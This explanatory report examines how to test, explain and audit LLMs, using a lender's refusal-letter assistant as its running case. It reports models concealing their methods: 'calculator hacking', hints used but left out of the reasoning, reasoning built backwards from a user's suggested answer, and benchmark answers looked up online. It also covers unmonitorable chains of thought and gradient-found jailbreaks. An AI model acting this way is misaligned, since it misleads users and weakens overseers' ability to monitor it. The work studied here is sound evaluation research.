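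Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

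A factor of ten is a wide margin, though it may be enough to decide whether a risk deserves more work. The method's bigger weakness is that it assumes no distribution shift. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, and people trying to misuse a model will adapt to it. The fit also depends on only ten prompts, so an unlucky test set can distort it.

Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular statement of how to make chlorine gas. This takes little compute, because the tester can multiply the model's probabilities for each token instead of drawing thousands of replies. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller experiment drew replies and searched them for keywords. There, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than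 half the time.

### Looking where failures are likely

Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate, with fewer samples, the probability that a model gives a harmful reply, whatever its wording. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then corrected the estimate for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it once in 10. Each time the altered model gives that reply, the tester counts it as 1/1,000 of a failure. In 500 tries the reply appears about 50 times, which counts as 0.05 failures, and 0.05/500 is the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably produce no failures in 500 tries.

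This method, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. However, the tester needs the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training, and a lender that rents a model from a supplier usually doesn't have them.

The same idea applies to prompts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics problems with blanks and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. The failures clustered around particular values. For one small model, 86% of the failures on a problem about mixing sugar and water came from versions with 1 cup of water in the ratio. The model treated the ratio as a conversion from cups to teaspoons. For another, 82% of the failures on a problem about juggling balls came from versions containing the fraction 2/7.

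Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly 10 million ordinary samples, many more than the 300,000 failure-free tests needed to put an upper bound on it. Kim and colleagues wrote a program that gradually learned which values caused failures, sampled those more often, and corrected the estimate for the uneven sampling. In the best case it needed 156 times fewer runs, but Kim and colleagues counted a majority vote over 16 of the model's answers as one run. With votes over only four answers, the reduction on the same problem almost disappeared. On the other problems, the reduction ranged from none to about 17-fold.

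The lender could use this approach for repayment calculations, where a program can fill in the loan amounts and check the answers. Refusal letters are harder, because nobody can list all the features that might cause a bad letter.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, offer a method that needs only prompts and replies and breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. To study excessively long replies, a tester could find the longest tenth, search near the prompts that produced them for still longer ones, and repeat. Three rounds reach events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The method generated its prompts with a random mathematical procedure, though, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the probabilities as rates in real use. It also needs failures that come in degrees, as excessive length does. It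 is harder to apply to a letter that names the wrong applicant, because letters that nearly made that mistake may show no sign of it.

To make their tests closer to real use, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI started from real conversations with an earlier model. They replaced the last reply with one from the unreleased model and used an LLM to check the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most forecasts of how often misbehaviour would occur were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how tools behaved, seem to have caused most of that error.

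This makes the tests resemble real use, but they can still miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. For a new product without past conversations, public chat records are a partial substitute. Williams and colleagues' estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private ones.

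### What three million tests would cost

Agents are expensive to test because each task can involve dozens of calls to a model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost, as of June 2026, of running recent models once through several software benchmarks. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks that involve fixing real bugs. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) gives prices for 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care from insurers and clinics. The last column shows the price per task multiplied by 3 million, the number of tests without a failure needed to put an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate.

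| Benchmark and model | One run | Tasks | Per task | 3 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 | $760 | 500 | $1.52 | $4.6 million |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $935 | 500 | $1.87 | $5.6 million |
| Commit0, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $64 | 54 | $1.19 | $3.6 million |
| Commit0, Claude 5 | $674 | 54 | $12.48 | $37 million |
| BABA-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna | $9 | 47 | $0.20 | $0.6 million |
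| BABA-Bench, Claude Opus 5 | $257 | 47 | $5.46 | $16 million |

Older figures are similar. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 each.

The last column is partly hypothetical, since no benchmark has 3 million tasks. Running the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified 6,000 times each would cost the same, but it would provide little information about other tasks. Results are imprecise even at the usual scale. Vasudevan and colleagues ran each of 14 models three times on every case, at a cost of $28 to $770 per model, and the typical 95% interval was 22 points wide. They could not show that the best model was better than the next five.

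A refusal letter is much cheaper to generate than an agent's work. At one cent each, 3 million letters would cost $30,000. But a loan officer who took two minutes per letter would need 100,000 hours to read them all, or about 50 years of full-time work. At $50 an hour, the reading would cost $5 million.

### Reading the transcripts and starting again

An agent's transcript is long, and the final result often doesn't show what went wrong. In BABA-Bench, agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those they broke a rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. A program could detect these violations because expert patient advocates had reviewed every case and specified the required outcomes and forbidden actions in advance. Experts have to do this again for every new kind of case.

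When nobody has written such rules, someone has to read the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues collected 2.5 billion tokens of them, perhaps 1.9 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 60 working years to read it all. Skipping repeated text would shorten this, since agents usually resend their history with each call and much of the text is duplicated. The researchers used an LLM to help search the transcripts from four benchmarks. They found agents that had looked up the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that one agent's software had leaked test data, which invalidated results they had already paid for.

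A clean test record also applies only to the system that was tested. Kapoor and colleagues report that some suppliers replaced a model without notice and kept its name. Several agents stopped working when OpenAI removed a setting from its interface for two models. A supplier can also withdraw a model. If 3 million clean tests had cost the lender $4.6 million and its supplier changed the model four times a year, repeating the tests after each change would cost more than $18 million a year.

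Old results are still useful because a new version usually resembles the last one. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4 predicted rates of misbehaviour about as well overall as a forecast that simply reused the rates from GPT-5.2. But the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was better for 8 of those 11. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so it could not have been predicted from earlier rates. Rates also varied considerably while the same model was in use, possibly because its standing instructions changed. It is hard to say how many old tests should count as evidence about a new version, and for a failure that has never appeared, the cautious choice is to count none of them.

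### Cheaper tests

Evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) recommends keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This rule comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing that models the chance of a right answer from a person's ability and a question's difficulty. In the simplest form of the theory, the information a question gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.21 when p is 0.3 or 0.7, and only 0.001 when p is 0.999.

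The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks but largely preserved the ranking of agents. In every condition that Ndzomga compared, the best method put at least 90% of pairs of agents in the right order on average. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable, especially for agents built on unfamiliar software.

The filter removes the tasks needed to find rare failures. A question that agents answer correctly 999 times in 1,000 does little to show which agent is best, so the filter drops it. The lender needs such questions because most of its work should be easy and it wants to know about the one failure. Kim and colleagues point out that methods for choosing smaller test sets are generally meant to measure overall capability, while theirs is meant to find failures on tasks that models almost always get right.

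Another way to save money is to stop runs early. Shi and colleagues trained a program on the past runs of other agents to predict whether a run would succeed. When its confidence is high enough, the program stops the run and records the prediction as the result. At their recommended settings, this cut the agents' steps by 13% to 26% on three benchmarks. It changed an agent's score by only one or two points on average and hardly changed the agents' ranking.

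On SWE-bench Verified, the program stopped about 35% of runs and recorded the correct result for about 95% of those, so it was wrong in roughly 17 of every 1,000 runs. Some of these errors are false successes and others false failures, so they partly cancel out in an average, but they would completely hide a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. So many tests are required that cutting the $4.6 million bill by a third would still leave about $3 million.

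An evaluator who stops a run early can also miss a failure. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that made its only change to the code at step 23 of 45, fixed the bug, and spent the remaining steps testing. Stopping there would have given the right result for about half the price. But if another agent fixed the bug at step 23 and deleted a customer's files at step 40, an evaluator who stopped it at step 23 would record a success.

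## Why it is hard to explain an output

When a test turns up a bad refusal letter, the lender's developers want to know the cause, because it determines which other letters are likely to be bad. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her, and in the United States the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the specific reasons. *Navigating LLM Ethics* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2024) adds that the opacity of LLMs makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a harmful output.

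### Explaining a loan classifier

Some conventional models need no separate explanation. Suppose the lender decides loans with this formula:

risk score = 10 + 4 × missed payments + 0.3 × debt as a percentage of income − years in work

It refuses anyone who scores above 26. An applicant with 3 missed payments, debts equal to 40% of her income and 5 years in work scores 10 + 12 + 12 − 5 = 29. She can check the sum herself, and she can see that with one fewer missed payment she would have scored 25 and got the loan. The explanation is complete because the model consists of nothing but the sum. (It explains the decision, not why people default. Years in work might matter only because older borrowers tend to have savings, which the formula leaves out.)

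Many classifiers are more complicated. A common type combines hundreds of decision trees, and the effect of an applicant's debts on its prediction may depend on her income. Analysts often explain such models with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the winnings of a group of players. In a loan model the players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average one. The value of feature i is:

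φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the prediction when the model receives only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when the model also receives feature i. The Shapley value of feature i is therefore the average change in the prediction from adding i, over every order in which the model could receive the features.

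Suppose a model uses only income and debts, and gives these estimates of one applicant's risk of default:

| What the model knows | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Income | 16% |
| Debts | 20% |
| Both | 34% |

Her income adds 6 points if it is included first and 14 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 10. Her debts add 10 points if included first and 18 if included second, so their value is 14. The two values add up to 24 points, the full difference between 10% and 34%.

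The calculation requires a choice about how to leave out an input. A classifier can't run with the income left blank, so the software usually fills in other borrowers' incomes and averages the predictions. Some of the resulting combinations, such as a tiny income with a huge mortgage, may match no real borrower, and different ways of filling in the input give different values. Even so, the values are useful. If postcode had a large value in many refusals, an auditor would have good reason to look for discrimination.

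### From ten features to a thousand words

An exact calculation needs a prediction for every subset of the features, so n features require 2^n predictions. That is 1,024 predictions for 10 features, and about 10^301 for a 1,000-word prompt if each word is a feature.

Analysts do not have to test every subset. A classifier with 50 features already has about 10^15 subsets, so they sample at random some of the orders in which features can be added. For the prompt, 1,000 random orders would take about a million runs of the LLM. At one cent a run, the lender would pay $10,000 to explain one letter. It could instead divide the prompt into 10 parts, such as the standing instructions, the credit file and the applicant's email, and treat each part as a feature. Running all 1,024 subsets would cost about $10, but it might show only that the credit file mattered most, which the lender could have guessed.

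Words also depend on one another more than the columns of a loan record do. Removing "not" from "she has not missed a payment" reverses the meaning, and removing "missed" leaves nonsense. Most subsets of a prompt's words are unlike anything an applicant would send, so the model's response to them may reveal little about how it handles the whole prompt.

Shapley values also divide a single number among the inputs, but an LLM's output is a passage. The lender could use the probability of the exact letter, but that depends partly on choices nobody cares about, such as "unable to" over "cannot". Calculating values for each of the letter's 200 tokens would produce 200,000 numbers. The lender could instead ask the LLM for one word, "approve" or "refuse", and explain that word's probability. This is manageable, but the file's contents may affect the model's output differently when it writes a full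 letter.

Some methods that need less computation use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes these methods as nearly impossible to apply to LLMs because the models are so large and often proprietary. This is about right for a lender that rents its model and can't access the weights, but too strong for a company that has them.

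### Asking the model for its reasons

Unlike a classifier, an LLM will answer if someone asks why it produced an output. The answer usually sounds plausible, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not state what actually caused the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* points out that faithfulness is hard to evaluate because there is no ground truth for explanations. A lender can check a model's predictions against records of who repaid, but there is no similar record for checking an LLM's explanation of why it wrote a letter the way it did.

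A language model's explanation of its own output can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe how the model produced that output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But its internal activity showed that one pathway had estimated the sum as about 92 while another had computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two together gave 95. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to add and to describe addition by separate processes. It learned the description from explanations in its training data, so the description matches how people add.

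Reasoning models might seem more trustworthy, because they write out their steps before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can affect the answer in a way that an explanation written afterwards cannot. But it can still leave out something that mattered. The usual way to check is to plant a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this in four steps:

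1. He gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. He asked again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed it.
3. He kept only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. An LLM judge read the chain of thought and decided whether it acknowledged relying on the hint.

A reasoning model's faithfulness rate is the share of cases in which its reasoning mentions a hint that influenced its answer. According to Young, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In a further experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

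Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer given in a written hint, and the hint was acknowledged in the model's reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. It also varied by type of hint, from 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key to 35.5% for hints presented as the model's own answer in an earlier conversation.

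DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, but this does not establish that models became much more faithful between the two. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition can change the rate greatly. When he used a different method, which first searched the reasoning for keywords, the rate for the professor hints rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Many chains of thought evidently mentioned the professor without making clear that the professor's opinion had determined the answer.

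The test probably also wrongly counts some cases as failures. Even at temperature zero, a model may switch answers because of a rounding difference rather than the hint, and then its explanation has no reason to mention the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the more general point that answers and explanations can both vary between identical runs, so a single run can't show whether an explanation is faithful. Asking each question several times without the hint would show how often the model switches anyway.

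The difference between the chain of thought and the final answer may be the most worrying result for the lender. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. The applicant receives only the letter, so she would not see most of these acknowledgements.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

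Hints in multiple-choice questions are rather artificial. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, used a task closer to an agent's work and tested 15 models, including the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model a question on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's preferences. This information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history, and it came either in the user's message or from a tool. They then counted how many of the answers that matched the user's preference had a chain of thought that stated an intention to tailor the answer.

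All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the preference. They also stated it less often when the information came from a tool instead of a user message, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. For every model, the share of all answers that matched the preference without any such statement in the chain of thought was higher with tools than with user messages, and a warning that someone would monitor the reasoning changed that gap by at most 7 points. The lender's agent would get much of its information through tools, so its chain of thought may be least informative about the most important sources, such as credit files and emails.

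Some of the matching answers may have been coincidences, though. Depending on the condition, 43% to 58% of answers matched the preference, and a model that always took the same side would match about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. But if information from tools influences models less, more of the matches in those cases could be coincidences, and there would be no influence for the chain of thought to mention.

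### When a stated reason is still useful

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the best evidence in favour of self-explanations. It tests whether other LLMs predict a model's behaviour better when they have the model's explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model in the study, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This result is compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation can name several things that influence a model and still omit another.

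Developers can test a model's stated reason by changing the input. Suppose the assistant recommends refusing a loan applicant and gives her short time in work as the reason. The developers run the same file 50 times and get 46 refusals. They change her two years in work to ten, run it another 50 times, and get 44 refusals, a difference that could easily be chance. Then they restore the two years, delete a loan officer's note that she "seemed nervous", and get 12 refusals in 50 runs. The note affected the recommendation far more than her time in work did.

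*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks of this kind on older models. One check is to ask a model how to edit a text so that its answer would change, then give it the edited text and see whether the answer changes. The results depended heavily on the model and the dataset, so a model whose explanations pass the check for file summaries may still give false ones for refusals. The lender would have to repeat the check for each task.

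### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study what happens inside an LLM while it produces an output. The company that trained it can inspect its weights, but they are harder to interpret than the lender's formula because there are billions of them and individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

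A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite this activity in a more readable form. It takes x, the list of numbers that the LLM produces at one point in its calculation for one token, and computes:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The list f is usually much longer than x. Each entry is the strength of one "feature", and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line tries to rebuild x from the features. During training, the software adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make this total as small as possible:

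‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second, weighted by λ, penalises active features, so only a few are active for any one token. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is most active. If those texts are all about Texas, the researchers label the feature "Texas".

The activity that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds can be a poor copy of the original. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, estimated how much worse a model's predictions become when the output of the best sparse autoencoders of the time replaces its activity at one point. The predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, so the features had missed activity that the predictions depend on.

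### How the model got from Dallas to Austin

A list of active features doesn't show how the model used them. Lindsey and colleagues tried to find out by drawing attribution graphs, which link features to one another and to the output:

1. They trained a replacement model in which 30 million features took over the work of many of Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons. The method is related to sparse autoencoders, but one feature can affect several later layers.
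2. They ran the replacement on a single prompt. They copied the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the output token.
4. They removed weak contributions, labelled the remaining features and grouped similar ones by hand.
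5. They suppressed or replaced groups of features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

A language model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. A reader can't tell which from the answer alone.

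In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated a group that promoted the names of capitals. Both routes led to "Austin". The graph also had a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

The researchers then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, it produced other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promoted capitals, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, it produced "Sacramento", which a purely memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain.

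The same method can show that a chain of thought is false. In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it couldn't do directly. The user suggested that the answer was 4. The written reasoning looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to fit it.

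These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, it can't explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

The work is also slow, because each graph explains only one token and a trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand it, plus time for the checks. At that rate, a 200-token refusal letter would take 200 to 400 hours. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes software that automates the grouping, but the results cover only two graphs, both about capitals.

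An auditor with white-box access (permission to inspect a model's weights and internal activity) could use a graph to investigate one suspicious decision. A graph would be much less useful for certifying that a model has no hidden problem. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss the part that matters, so a search that finds nothing is only modest evidence of safety.

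### What changed by the end of 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer focuses mainly on describing a whole model in this way. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had spent the past year moving towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misbehaviour that isn't mentioned in a model's reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

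An output is hard to explain partly because chains of thought may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do more of its work internally shows less of that work in the text, even if everything it writes is true.

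In a small study in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of wrong answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 questions with two possible answers, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. They traced the errors to a feature associated with refusal, which kept the model from attending to the correct option. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%. This is stronger evidence than the model's own explanation would have been, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and most of the effect disappeared.

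Other new methods try to make internal activity quicker to read. The Jacobian lens lists the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that picks up intermediate steps more reliably. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of an LLM to describe a piece of internal activity in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activity from the description. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't rebuild the activity well.

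Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test, though it hadn't written this. But the method's training rewards accurate reconstruction of that activity and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so a description could be plausible but wrong, like the model's account of how it added 36 and 59. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods.

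Researchers still disagree about which units to study. *Circuits Updates* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that they may be unnecessary, because most neurons are understandable with better tools and some ordinary improvements to a network's design. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, and presents the idea as a working hypothesis. The Information covered it under the title *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. If Cammarata is right, reading a large model could become much easier, but an auditor can't rely on that yet.

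### Using a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations of opaque models, and recommends using models simple enough to read. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is right for 90% of applicants, the other 10% get a false reason and can't tell.

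Rudin argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones, or nearly so, when the data consist of meaningful columns, as loan records do. In her best-known example, a short list of rules using age, sex and past offences predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts. She also argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This underspecification makes a held-out score less trustworthy, but it helps here because the lender can choose the most readable of the good models.

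Her argument is strong for the lender's decisions, but it can't cover the letters, because a four-term formula can't write them. The lender could use the formula to make each decision and the LLM to write a letter based on the result, such as three missed payments and debts equal to 40% of income. The lender then has a ground truth for the reasons in the letter, and a loan officer can check each draft against it without knowing anything about the LLM's internals. If the LLM also extracts the number of missed payments from bank statements, the officer can check that number against the statements too.

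This arrangement gives up some of the benefits of using an LLM. An LLM could consider an applicant's explanation that she missed three payments while she was in hospital, but the formula can't. However, if the lender lets the LLM decide whether a hospital stay excuses missed payments, it no longer knows exactly why it refused the next applicant who had been in hospital.

### Testing without an explanation

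People also rely on many things they can't explain. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019, pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, though they had good evidence that it did. On this view, the lender should measure how often the assistant's letters are wrong, and whether they are wrong more often for some groups of applicants. It can do this without knowing how the LLM chooses its words.

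For most letters this seems right. A clear letter that gives the correct reasons is no worse when nobody can explain how the model produced it, and a loan officer could read dozens of letters with the effort it takes to produce one attribution graph. A developer can also compare two prompts by their error rates without explaining either.

The comparison with aspirin is weaker for LLMs because aspirin is the same substance in every trial and pharmacy, whereas an LLM and its uses can change. A model can also get good results for a bad reason, as the skin-lesion model did by relying on surgical ink marks. Someone who knew about the marks could have tested the model on images without them.

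Explanations are therefore most valuable when they lead to a test nobody had thought of, and when a single failure is serious enough to justify days of work. Suppose the assistant once recommends refusing an applicant because of her nationality, and the developers rewrite the prompt. If the next 1,000 recommendations show no sign of the problem, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. If the developers have found the cause, they can write cases that would trigger the failure and check whether the new prompt prevents it.

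## What can be learned from outputs alone

People call an LLM a black box in two senses. It can mean that nobody, including the company that trained the LLM, fully understands how it turns a prompt into a reply, or that its owner shows outsiders only its replies. A model can be a black box in one sense but not the other. Anyone can download and inspect the weights of some LLMs, but those weights are still hard to interpret. The lender's four-term formula for refusing loans would be a black box to applicants if the lender kept it secret, although most of them could understand it if they saw it.

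Research may slowly improve understanding of how models work, but a model's owner decides whether to keep its details secret. That secrecy affects everyone who has to judge the model from outside, including regulators, journalists and a lender that rents its model from a supplier.

### Kinds of access

An audit is a structured check of a system against set criteria, often by someone from outside the company. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits by what the auditor is allowed to see. The last column applies these categories to the lender's assistant.

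| Access | What the auditor gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to prompts of the auditor's choice | Change an applicant's name and compare the letters |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as token probabilities | See that "refuse" had a probability of 49% when the assistant wrote "approve" |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and gradients, and permission to train the model further | Draw an attribution graph for a suspicious refusal |
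| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and results of internal tests | Read the supplier's own test reports |

An auditor can have outside-the-box access together with any other kind of access. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the company's servers but can't copy the weights.

### The case against relying on replies

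An auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts and has to guess which ones matter. Any failure the auditor finds is real, but finding none is weak evidence that the model has none. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Replies don't show which part of a product produced them, either. If an assistant declines to discuss an applicant's religion, the model may have learned to avoid the subject, or a separate filter may have caught a word in the prompt. The difference matters because a misspelling might get past the filter.

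White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. Suppose an auditor wants to find 20 tokens that make a model give a forbidden reply when they are added to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are a million ways to change just one of the 20. An auditor who has gradients can estimate which changes would most increase the probability of the forbidden reply, and try only those. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. (Auditors without white-box access can sometimes borrow the results. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights are secret, were prompts that researchers had developed on open models.)

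An auditor who can train the model further can also look for abilities that the developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Outside-the-box access can include information about the training data and the developer's own tests. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked, and an auditor who knows which tests the developer has already run can choose different ones.

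Some of the benefits of white-box access are still mostly hypothetical. Casper and colleagues suggest that an auditor could find strong evidence that a model doesn't flatter users' politics by showing that its internal activity contains no trace of those politics. But an LLM that has just read a political remark will probably contain some trace of it, whether or not it flatters the user. The usefulness of white-box access is also limited by the methods for interpreting a model's internal activity. Attribution graphs, one such method, still give little insight into most prompts.

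### The case for black-box access as a minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that an auditor needs, at minimum, permission to query the finished model, known as black-box access. They compare this with seeing the training data, the training procedure, or the model's design without its weights. None of these determines how the model behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce different models, as Google's fifty image classifiers showed. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component.

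They also see practical advantages in black-box audits, which expose few trade secrets. An auditor can run one before release and test situations that haven't come up yet. The same test works if the developer changes the model's design, and it works on a competitor's model. Software is also easier to test than people are. To test a firm's human recruiters this way, an auditor would have to gather them all and ask them to assess invented applications, and the recruiters could easily pretend to be fairer than they are.

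Cen and Alur don't think black-box access is always enough. An auditor can't tell from a model's replies what the developers intended or whether they took reasonable care, which often matters in law. Around 2017, one of Facebook's formulas for ranking posts weighted reactions, such as the angry face, five times as heavily as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the formula could have questioned it years earlier.

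The two papers agree that auditors should have at least black-box access and that some questions require more. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, while Casper and colleagues think closer scrutiny generally requires deeper access. Neither paper measured how much additional access improves an audit.

### Measuring what access is worth

Cen later helped to measure this. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, gave a simulated auditor different amounts of access, data and computing power and tested it on three tasks. The auditor was a probe, a small neural network that learns to do one auditing task from examples. For each task, the experiment worked like this:

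1. The researchers collected cases for which they knew the right answer, such as replies already labelled as honest or lies.
2. They chose how much the probe could see. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, so access could range from the final output alone, through the scores behind it, to more and more of the layers, starting with the one nearest the output.
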